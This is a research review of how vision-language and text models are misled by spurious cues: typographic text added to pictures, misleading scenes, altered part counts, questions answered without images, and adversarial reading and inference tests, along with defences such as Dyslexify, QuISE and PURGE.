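Among the matching models, size had no noticeable relation to accuracy on the handwritten notes. Larger question-answering models generally did better, but accuracy did not rise steadily with size. LLaVA did not improve between 7 and 13 billion parameters, then gained 27 points at 34 billion. All the LLaVA models use the same image encoder, the OpenAI model in the first row of the table, so the improvement must come from the language model. However, the 34-billion version's language model may be better for reasons other than size, and this version also beat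 the much larger Llama 3.2 Vision.

Westerhoff and colleagues tried replacing LLaVA's image encoder because it is so easily misled. When tested on its own, the new encoder lost 25 points of accuracy when the handwritten word was added, compared with 65 for the old one. But LLaVA lost 44 points with the new encoder and 42 with the old. A possible reason, noted by Hufe and colleagues, is that models like LLaVA also use the encoder's outputs for individual patches of the picture, and the written word can reach the language model through those.

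Westerhoff and colleagues found that telling the model not to be fooled by typographic attacks made little difference either. Lu and colleagues tested a more elaborate prompt, which told the model to inspect the picture for suspicious text before answering. It raised InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy on the handwritten notes from 78.7% to 89.4% but lowered LLaVA-OneVision-8B's from 92.9% to 86.9%.

### Text written to fit the picture or the question

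By 2026, sticky notes with unrelated words were no longer a hard test for the better models. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini scored 99.1% on the handwritten notes. It did worse on two collections with more carefully chosen text. It scored 86.8% on SceneTAP, whose makers planned the words and their position to suit the scene, and 54.8% on a collection where a vision-language model had written misleading text for each picture. InternVL3.5-8B scored only 4.5% on that last collection. The models would have got some of these questions wrong even without the text.

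*When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) describes tests in which researchers wrote one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question onto the frames of a video. On the VideoMME benchmark, accuracy fell from 42.7% to 7.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 74.1% to 58.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3-VL-8B must often have chosen the answer written on the screen, because guessing without seeing the scene would almost certainly have scored above 7.1%. The added text addressed the exact question being asked, so the results don't indicate how often ordinary captions or signs mislead a model.

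In other tasks, written text is normally good evidence, as when a person uses the language of a street sign to guess the country. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) adds conflicting text to pictures of places and asks models which country each one shows. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 37.7% and GPT-4o mini 56.8% on the benchmark's measure of how often the added text prevailed. More worryingly, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged only 35.2% of the altered pictures as inconsistent, and GPT-4o mini only 13.9%. The test covered just these two models.

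### A watermark and a word compared

The carton watermark and the misleading word both add writing to a picture without changing the object. The presence of the watermark's characters mattered more than their content, but with the misleading word the content matters most, as Lu and colleagues showed by altering the added text in 600 pictures. Two models averaged 57.1% accuracy with the original misleading text. Blurring, rotating, shrinking or fading it, or changing its font, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Replacing it with a vaguer word, turning it into gibberish or deleting it raised accuracy to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on the pictures without added text. In a second experiment, they found that text irrelevant to the question did little harm, whether or not it fitted the picture.

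The watermark can mislead a model without anyone intending it, in any picture that happens to have similar characters across the middle. But it mostly leads to one wrong answer, "carton", and developers who know about it can train against it. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures with randomly added watermarks. This cut the model's drop in accuracy on ImageNet-W from 25.4 to 5.8 points and left its ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Someone who adds a word to deceive a model can choose which wrong answer it gives, so training against a single pattern would not cover every case. Training a model to ignore all writing would also stop it from reading menus, road signs and charts.

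### Defences and their cost in reading

Hufe and colleagues' method, Dyslexify, ranks CLIP's attention heads by how much they focus on text and switches them off one at a time. It keeps a head switched off if this improves accuracy on pictures with misleading words, and it allows accuracy on ordinary pictures to fall by less than one percentage point. The method disables at most about a tenth of the heads. Across five model sizes, accuracy on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes with wrong names typed onto them rose by 17 to 22 points, but stayed 6 to 14 points below accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

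On pictures without misleading text, the altered models lost at most 1.7 points of accuracy, on a dataset of aircraft. These tests require recognising objects, so they don't measure the lost ability to read. Hufe and colleagues recommend the altered models for uses where manipulated text is a bigger risk than not being able to read. Their example is a CLIP model that classifies skin lesions. Added text lowered its accuracy by up to 22%, and the method recovered most of the loss.

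QuISE, a method by Lu and colleagues, is meant to preserve the model's ability to read text in pictures, and it works without access to the model's internals. It finds text that could affect the answer and makes two copies of the picture, replacing the text with a different irrelevant word in each. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it uses the model's answer for the original picture. A question such as "What does the sign say?" should produce two different answers, so QuISE would keep the original one.

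Across four models, QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that the misleading text had caused, and it spoiled about 1% or less of the answers that were already right. It caused no loss of accuracy on ordinary object recognition. The cost appears in questions that require reading. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with one, two or three edited copies of each picture:

| Rule for using the edited answer | Errors corrected | Reading score kept |
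|---|---|---|
| One copy, always used | 76.5% | 40.5% |
| Two copies must agree (QuISE) | 73.9% | 80.5% |
| Three copies must agree | 72.4% | 83.2% |

Requiring the model's answers to match on two copies of a picture doubles the share of its reading score that it keeps, and lowers the share of errors corrected by less than three points. The model still loses about a fifth of its reading score, presumably because it sometimes gives the same wrong answer for both copies when the necessary text is missing.

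It is unclear whether models must lose some reading ability to resist misleading words. Westerhoff and colleagues note that LLaVA models with larger language models read better and are misled less by the notes. But they also cite a 2024 study by Kimura and colleagues in which models that read better were more easily misled. The pictures in that study contained instructions to carry out a different task, which a model can follow only if it can read them.

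## Misleading scenes shown to vision-language models

Ordinary objects in a picture can mislead a vision-language model too. If someone in the picture is holding an umbrella, a model may answer that the weather is rainy even though the sun is out. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 cases of this kind. They could not start from the training data, because nobody can check every link between cues and answers in pictures gathered from the web. They started from a model's mistakes instead and worked in five steps:

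1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, taken from public benchmarks, and kept the 11,225 that it got wrong.
2. They asked GPT-4o whether a spurious correlation explained each mistake and which cue was responsible. GPT-4o accepted 1,717 of the mistakes. People reviewed those, corrected the named cue where necessary, and accepted 194.
3. For each of the 194 questions, GPT-4o wrote two short descriptions of a new scene with the same right answer, such as a sunny street with and without an umbrella.
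4. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, made ten pictures from each description, and people checked that the pictures matched.
5. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answered the question for all the pictures. Yang and colleagues kept a question if at least one of these models scored at least 30 points lower with the cue than without it. This left 124.

The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains the 124 original pictures and the ten generated pictures with the cue for each, or 1,364 items in all.

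The last step resembles a paired test, but the generator draws every scene afresh, so the two sets of pictures differ in more than the cue. It is also a loose filter, since 30 points is only three pictures out of ten. If a cue had no effect and each model answered 80% of the pictures correctly, chance would still produce a gap that large about 8% of the time for one model, and about 22% of the time for at least one of three if their errors were independent. Some harmless cues therefore probably passed. But at that rate, chance alone would have kept about 42 of the 194 questions, and the filter kept 124.

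The counts are weak evidence of how common such mistakes are. The 124 questions make up 1.1% of GPT-4o's errors, but people only reviewed the errors that GPT-4o had attributed to a spurious correlation. They rejected almost nine in ten of those attributions, so GPT-4o classifies its own errors poorly and may have missed many real cases.

### Scores below guessing

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest from early 2025, and this table includes eight of them. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same benchmarks.

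| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.9% | 24.0% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
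| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models scored below guessing on the original pictures. GPT-4o's low score follows from the selection, which kept only original pictures that it had already got wrong. The other models were not used in that first selection step, so their scores are more informative. Difficulty alone should lower a model's accuracy towards the 40.7% expected from guessing, so a score well below that means something leads the model to a particular wrong answer.

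GPT-4o scored 30 points higher on the generated pictures than on the originals, compared with 18 for o3 and 7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Yang and colleagues expected some gain because the generated pictures are simpler. The rest of GPT-4o's gain probably comes from how the pictures were selected, which made GPT-4o look weaker on the originals than it is. CounterAnimal similarly exaggerated the weakness of the CLIP model used to select its photographs.

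The ranking of the models means little, because each of the 124 original pictures counts for 0.8 percentage points and some models scored quite differently in the preprint by Yang and colleagues than in the conference version. Llama 3.2 11B fell from 37.9% in the preprint to 25.3% in the conference version, while LLaVA-1.6 rose from 15.3% to 29.7%.

Not every item involves a spurious correlation in the usual sense. About a third concern objects that often occur together, as when a model says that someone walking with ski poles is skiing. Another 37% concern whatever dominates the picture. In one of these, asked about a person sitting in the corner, a model describes a figure jumping in the middle. A model can make that mistake by attending to the wrong person, even if no two things are linked in its training data.

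### Warnings and further training

Yang and colleagues tried two ways of prompting the models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures from 16.1% to 25.0% but did not help Qwen2.5-VL-7B or Llama 3.2 11B. Warning the models about spurious features and asking them to list possible ones before answering worked better. Accuracy rose to 51.6% for Qwen, 50.0% for Llama and 41.9% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's improved score was still only at the level of guessing. On ordinary questions, the warning changed accuracy by no more than about two points.

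Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained the models on some cues and tested them only on new ones.

| Fine-tuned on | Qwen, new cues | Qwen, ordinary questions | Llama, new cues | Llama, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Original pictures | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
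| Generated pictures with the cue | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Qwen's accuracy on new cues rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, though the test contained only about 25 original pictures. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of ignoring a dominant cue and considering the whole scene. They interpret the drop on ordinary questions as a sign that part of models' usual accuracy comes from shortcuts.

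In every misleading training picture, the answer that the scene suggests is wrong, so a model could also do well by learning to reject the obvious answer, without understanding scenes any better. This would work especially well on questions with two options, where rejecting the obvious answer leaves only the right one. Guessing scores 40.7%, so if every question has two or four options, about 63% of them have two. Rejecting the obvious answer would also lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where that answer is usually right. Testing a model on pictures in which the person with the umbrella really is standing in the rain could show whether it understands scenes better or has only learned to reject the obvious answer.

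### Familiar things with the wrong number of parts

In the umbrella example, the right answer is the same with or without the cue. A harder test changes the right answer and keeps everything else the same. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, did this with things whose parts most people could count from memory. They added a leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They also altered flags, chess positions and game boards. Their questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

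The five models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1, correctly identified and counted everything in a set of unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar version. The models counted the legs correctly for 1.0% of the three-legged birds and 2.5% of the five-legged mammals.

The background contributed to these errors. When Vo and colleagues masked it out, accuracy rose by about 21 points. Writing the subject's name in the picture, for example "Adidas" on the four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by two to six points. But some errors did not depend on knowledge of the subject. Vo and colleagues drew new grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a simple pattern, then changed one cell. Models often gave the number that would have fit the pattern.

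A familiar count is an unusual kind of spurious feature. Nearly every photographed chicken has two legs, so a model that recognises a chicken and answers "two" will almost always be right. The altered pictures were chosen adversarially, so the 17% figure is not an estimate of how often models will be wrong about chickens. The weakness matters when someone asks for a count because it might be unusual, as when a vet's assistant records an injury or an inspector looks for a missing part.

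### Later tests of altered counts

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and better controls. Vo and colleagues had included large counts, such as the rows of a game board, which models may get wrong simply because counting many things is hard. Alzahrani and colleagues used mostly small counts. An image generator made 554 pairs of pictures meant to differ only in the number of one part, such as a rabbit's ears, and people checked every pair. Each question had four options.

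| | Usual count | Altered count |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| 16 models, average | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The open model Gemma-4-31B scored highest on the altered pictures, at 64.6%. The models' average is well above the 17% that Vo and colleagues found, but the pictures are different, so models may have improved by less than the gap between the two averages. The multiple-choice format explains little of the gap, since the models averaged 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves.

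When the models were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual count 77% of the time. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that poor counting would have scattered the errors over many numbers. This is only partly right, because a model that miscounts by one will often answer "four" when a picture shows five legs instead of the usual four, without relying on prior knowledge. Removing a part misled the models more often than adding one. They gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of pictures with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with a part added. Removing a part was also the more realistic change, since five-legged dogs are much rarer than three-legged ones.

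Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for most tests. Switching it on for four open models raised their average accuracy by only 3.8 points. The researchers did not try this with the two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Telling all the models that some pictures were altered and to count only what was visible raised the average by 4.3 points.

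The effect also depends on the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on original pictures but only 15.1% on altered ones, and 84.5% of its answers on the altered pictures gave the usual count. But on questions about industrial pictures, it did better on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%).

### Whether models detect the altered part

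A model might give the usual count because it fails to detect the extra leg, or because it detects the leg but still answers from prior knowledge. A better image encoder would help only with the first failure.

Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, argue that the visual information is usually available. They had three models answer each question about an odd scene eight times, with some randomness in the wording. The share of questions with at least one right answer was 15 to 22 points higher for eight attempts than for one. This is weak evidence, because repeated guessing also raises that share. A model that picks at random among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts.

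Ling and colleagues' training experiment is more convincing. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on written descriptions of odd scenes and questions about them, without any pictures. The model's average accuracy on three sets of odd pictures rose from 66.8% to 80.4%. The training left the image encoder unchanged, so the encoder must already have passed on enough information to answer many of the questions the model had got wrong. The model might have learned to prefer strange answers, as with SpuriVerse, but Ling and colleagues report that it kept its general abilities.

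Alzahrani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by examining the models' internal workings. When a model gave the usual count, its attention to the parts it was supposed to count was lower, meaning that its answer drew less on those areas of the picture. Increasing the attention on those areas reduced the errors. In another experiment, blurring everything except the counted parts made the animal or object harder to recognise and raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Replacing its name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference. The models therefore seem to retrieve the usual count when they recognise the thing in the picture, even if the question doesn't specifically name it.

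### Answers without a picture

Models can sometimes answer correctly from the question alone. In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four models the questions from six widely used image and video benchmarks without the pictures, and did not tell them that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the pictures. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

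These percentages make pictures look less important than they are, because they count lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about X-rays and other scans. A model that scored 70% with the scans could toss a coin without them and still keep 71% of its accuracy. If $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are a model's accuracies with and without pictures, and $g$ is the accuracy of guessing, a fairer measure is

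$$\frac{A_{\text{without}}-g}{A_{\text{with}}-g}.$$

Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without pictures on three benchmarks, so this measure can be calculated for them. MicroVQA asks about microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM about medical cases, and MMMU-Pro about academic subjects. Guessing scores 20% on the first two, which have five options per question, and 25% on MMMU-Pro, which has four.

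| Model and benchmark | With pictures | Without | Share kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

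On this measure, pictures account for about half of GPT-5.1's performance above chance and 65% to 75% of Gemini 3 Pro's. The share that remains without pictures is large for tests that are supposed to measure vision.

The text of a medical question can contain legitimate clues, such as a patient's age and symptoms, which make some diagnoses more likely than others and which a doctor would use too. It can also contain clues that have nothing to do with medicine. To test how much such clues could help a model, Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and fine-tuned it on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it did better than every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

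The wording of the questions must therefore be strongly linked to the right answers. That link is a spurious correlation in a test of X-ray reading, and it also appears in the test set because the same process produced the training and test questions. The radiologists had no chance to learn it. The larger models had not trained on ReXVQA in this way, so the result does not show that they used the same clues. But Asadi and colleagues also found that just naming the benchmark in the prompt raised the accuracy of leading models, which suggests that those models had learned some patterns specific to it.

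### What leaving out the picture can test

Removing the picture, like suppressing texture in a photograph, measures only how well a model performs without that information. The model could still use the picture when it has one and rely on the question only when it doesn't. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images. A test in which the sources conflict, like the one with altered animals and logos, would show which source a model follows.

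Their method for cleaning up benchmarks comes closer to such a test. It removes every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without the picture. This eliminated 74% to 77% of the questions in the three benchmarks, but much of that is again due to luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, the method would discard about 49% of the questions in a benchmark that contained no clues, because at least one model would guess right.

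Keeping only the questions for which the text led every model to a wrong answer is a form of adversarial filtering. With the pictures restored, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, which is below guessing. Because only 240 questions were left, the low score could be partly bad luck, but it suggests that GPT-5.1 often relied on the text and gave the wrong answer it implied, even when the model had the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, scored about the same on the cleaned version of MMMU-Pro (68.2%) as on the original (68.0%).

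Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures that did not exist. On average, the leading models they tested confidently described the imaginary pictures more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that they had not supplied, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or no diagnosis. Its frequent answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an image fails to upload, a model could therefore invent an urgent diagnosis.

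### Removing links between objects and settings

When a setting usually contains a certain object, a model can also report that object in pictures where it is absent. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents PURGE, a method for removing such links by further training. In its most successful version, a language model first proposes things that often accompany an object, and a detector looks for them in photographs. PURGE then builds two training sets, a retain set $D_r$ with pictures of the object without its usual setting and a forget set $D_f$ with pictures of the setting without the object.

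The training question is always whether the object is in the picture. In the simplest form, training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log P(\text{yes})\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log P(\text{yes})\big].$$

The first term rewards the model for answering "yes" when the object appears in an unusual place. The second penalises it for answering "yes" when the setting appears without the object, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. The variant that did best on most tests also compares the model with its original version, so the penalty falls mainly on answers that are still as confident as before.

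Before this training, the model reported the absent object in 56% to 65% of pictures that showed only its setting. Afterwards, it did so in 12% to 23%, depending on the version of PURGE and the kind of picture. On a set of pictures grouped by object and context, worst-group accuracy rose from 32.0% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.6-7B and from 46.3% to 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

PURGE seems to reduce accuracy much less than fine-tuning on SpuriVerse does. Across three benchmarks, fewer than 1% of LLaVA's answers changed from right to wrong after PURGE. But those benchmarks test for invented objects and misleading cues, which PURGE trains against, whereas fine-tuning on SpuriVerse lowered accuracy on general questions. The PURGE paper is also inconsistent about LLaVA's accuracy on one of the three benchmarks, giving 71.9% in one table and 78.3% in another.

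### Finding links that nobody suspected

PURGE needs a list of objects and of the things that might accompany them. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, developed a way to find links that nobody thought to look for, using models like CLIP that rank pictures by how well they match a search term. Their method writes a caption for every picture in a collection and extracts the things that the captions mention. For each such thing $e$, it compares how often $e$ appears among the top-ranked pictures with how often it appears in the whole collection:

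$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e).$$

In a collection of faces, one model ranked smiling people higher for the search term "good". For "person", it ranked Asian women higher, and their share of the top results was 19 percentage points above their share of the whole collection. Parent and colleagues looked for the same links between search terms and traits in a second collection of faces. Of the 15 strongest links they could check, 14 had the same direction in both collections.

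The captions come from another model, which has its own biases. Suppose this model mentions $e$ in a share $\alpha$ of the pictures that contain $e$ and a share $\beta$ of those that do not. Parent and colleagues prove that the expected measured difference is $(\alpha-\beta)$ times the true one. As long as the captions are better than chance, errors shrink the difference but do not reverse it. However, the proof assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for the top-ranked pictures as for the rest. If the captioning model also associates "good" with smiling, it may mention smiles more often in the top-ranked pictures, and the measured link would then be too strong.

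Parent and colleagues also ran their method on the pictures of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, and found that the captions often mentioned water, ocean, trees and forest. This doesn't show that any model used the backgrounds to identify the birds. The method measures which pictures a model favors, not how many mistakes this causes. A search term such as "good" has no right answer against which to measure accuracy, so a person has to decide whether the link does any harm.

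## Reading tests with reworded or added sentences

Before most of these image tests existed, Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) added misleading sentences to paragraphs from SQuAD, a reading test with 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer to each question is a phrase from the paragraph. One paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. A model answered correctly until Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, after which it answered "Jeff Dean".

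The added sentence is about another man and another game, so the right answer is still Elway. But the sentence shares words with the question and contains a name. A model can answer many ordinary questions by finding the sentence that best matches the question's words and picking a name or number from it. That method can fail here because the best match may be the added sentence. Later tests similarly added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems.

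A program wrote the first drafts of these sentences. It changed names, numbers and adjectives in the question, chose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, and combined the two into a statement. Crowd workers, people paid online for small tasks, corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that answered the question. This left up to five sentences per question, and Jia and Liang used whichever made the model's answer worst.

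Accuracy here is the F1 score, which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the right one. Adding the most damaging sentence lowered the average for 16 models from 75.4 to 36.4. Adding a randomly chosen sentence lowered it to 46.6, so about a quarter of the drop comes from choosing the most damaging one.

People's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5 with the most damaging sentence, but only to 89.2 with a random one. Jia and Liang explain that anyone who answers several versions of a question will sometimes make a mistake, and the adversarial score counts only the worst version. The added sentence supplied 27.3% of people's wrong answers, compared with 96.6% for the four models they studied most closely. The models would not have chosen answers from the added sentence so consistently if the questions had only become harder in general.

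Training one model on similar sentences raised its score on the altered paragraphs from 34.8 to 70.4, but the gain nearly disappeared when Jia and Liang moved the misleading sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers. On that test, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the original scored 34.3. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) explains that such training creates new cues, since a model can learn to ignore the last sentence and to reject a fixed list of fake answers.

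### Sentences that share words

Another much-studied cue is word overlap in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) implies a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answer "implies" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. To test this, they used sentence templates to build HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs with this overlap. The premise implies the hypothesis in half of the pairs.

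HANS covers the general cue and two narrower forms of it. The table shows results for BERT, a 2018 language model, after fine-tuning on MNLI, a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set.

| Cue | Example in which the cue misleads | BERT, cue is right | BERT, cue misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The premise contains all the hypothesis's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
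| The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| The hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

HANS has only two possible answers, "implies" and "does not imply", so random guessing would score 50%. Three other models scored 11% or less on examples where the cue suggested the wrong answer.

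Crowd workers got 76% of the HANS pairs right, well below the 92% that an earlier study found for MNLI, so HANS is harder for people as well as for models. But their accuracy was about the same whether the words shared by the two sentences suggested the right answer (75%) or the wrong one (77%), so the shared words do not explain their mistakes. Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. Other research had shown that BERT can tell the subject of a sentence from its object, but it got every pair wrong when the two were swapped, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". MNLI does little to train a model to use word order in such pairs, because 2,158 of its training pairs support the general cue and only 261 contradict it. Those 261 make up 0.07% of the training set, too few to affect the average loss much. About half of them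 also have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could handle these with a separate rule about "not".

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's scores on HANS rose to about 100%, and its score on MNLI did not fall. They then left some kinds of sentence out of the added data to test whether BERT would still improve on them. On one kind, it got worse. "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors", and BERT originally got all such pairs right, but it got none right after training in which the only passive sentences added were misleading ones. BERT had probably learned that a passive premise never implies the hypothesis, which is another spurious correlation.

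However, some of the improvement transferred when McCoy and colleagues tested BERT on comparisons that other researchers had written, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. When the two sentences in a pair shared words but one did not imply the other, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences and from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### How annotators' habits create cues

The link between shared words and implication comes partly from the way people wrote the training pairs. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined MNLI and an earlier collection, SNLI. For SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three hypotheses about it, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Researchers use the term "annotation artefacts" for the patterns that such workers leave in the data.

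Deleting words from the caption that serves as the premise is an easy way to write a true hypothesis. In SNLI, 8.8% of the true hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the three labels were equally common, a hypothesis made entirely of the premise's words would be true about 96% of the time.

The workers also often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" for "dog", to write something true. To write something that might be true, they added a purpose or a reason, which made these hypotheses longer. For false hypotheses, they used negations, or words such as "sleeping" that contradict most activities. The instructions probably encouraged some of this. They paired the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" with the true hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were later among the words most strongly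 linked to the label for true hypotheses.

To measure how much these habits reveal, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, it scored 52% to 54%, compared with about 35%. In 2018, Poliak and colleagues found that classifiers given only the hypothesis beat always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019).

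Like a test without the picture, a test without the premise shows that cues exist, but not that a model uses them when it has both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test sets into an easy part, which the classifier without premises had classified correctly, and a hard part, which it had misclassified. The best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Some of this gap may reflect harder sentences, because the split is a form of adversarial filtering. The score on the hard part is more than twice what guessing would give, so the model must have relied considerably on the premise.

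Deleting the easy pairs from the training data can replace one spurious cue with another. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in the other two classes and becomes a cue for them. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the classes instead.

### Small edits that change the answer

The tests with shared words and added sentences each target a cue that someone already suspected. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a method that doesn't require knowing the cue in advance. An expert makes a small edit to an item from an existing test set so that the right answer changes but most of the text, including any unknown cues in it, stays the same. The edited versions of one item form a contrast set. For example, a film review complains that the film "fails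 miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience", and the edited version says it "creates a deep connection".

The experts made edits that change the correct answer, but they did not look at a model's answers while editing, because that would have produced a collection of one model's mistakes. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and also tested people on four of them.

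| Dataset and task | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM, whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref, whom or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES, applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

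In the comparisons with people, the models lost 5 to 15 points and the people lost 0 to 7. Harder questions could account for almost half of the model's loss on Quoref, but they explain almost none of it on the film reviews. The figures for people are rough because the researchers tested themselves, on as few as 100 items per dataset. The largest loss was on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over a passage. The model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, but there is no comparison with people for this dataset.

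Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every version right, including the original. Each film review set has one original and one edited version, and consistency was 77.8%, so the model got at least one version wrong in 22.2% of the pairs. Its error rates on the two versions, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to 22.0%, so it can hardly ever have got both wrong. Since there are only two possible labels and the experts had reversed the opinion in the edited version, the model gave both versions the same label in about 22% of the pairs.

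Consistency is harder to interpret when the sets are larger. NLVR2 asks whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs. Accuracy was 76.4% on the originals and 61.1% on the edited versions, but consistency was only 30.1%. Each set has about two edited versions on average, so independent errors alone would give roughly

$$0.764\times 0.611^2\approx 0.29.$$

The 30.1% therefore adds little to what the accuracies already indicate.

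One of the clearest failures was in identifying which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A program that analyses sentence structure got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that its answer usually depended on the words "demanded talks with" and not on what came next. The same program was 95.7% accurate on a standard test of sentence structure, where such pairs are rare.

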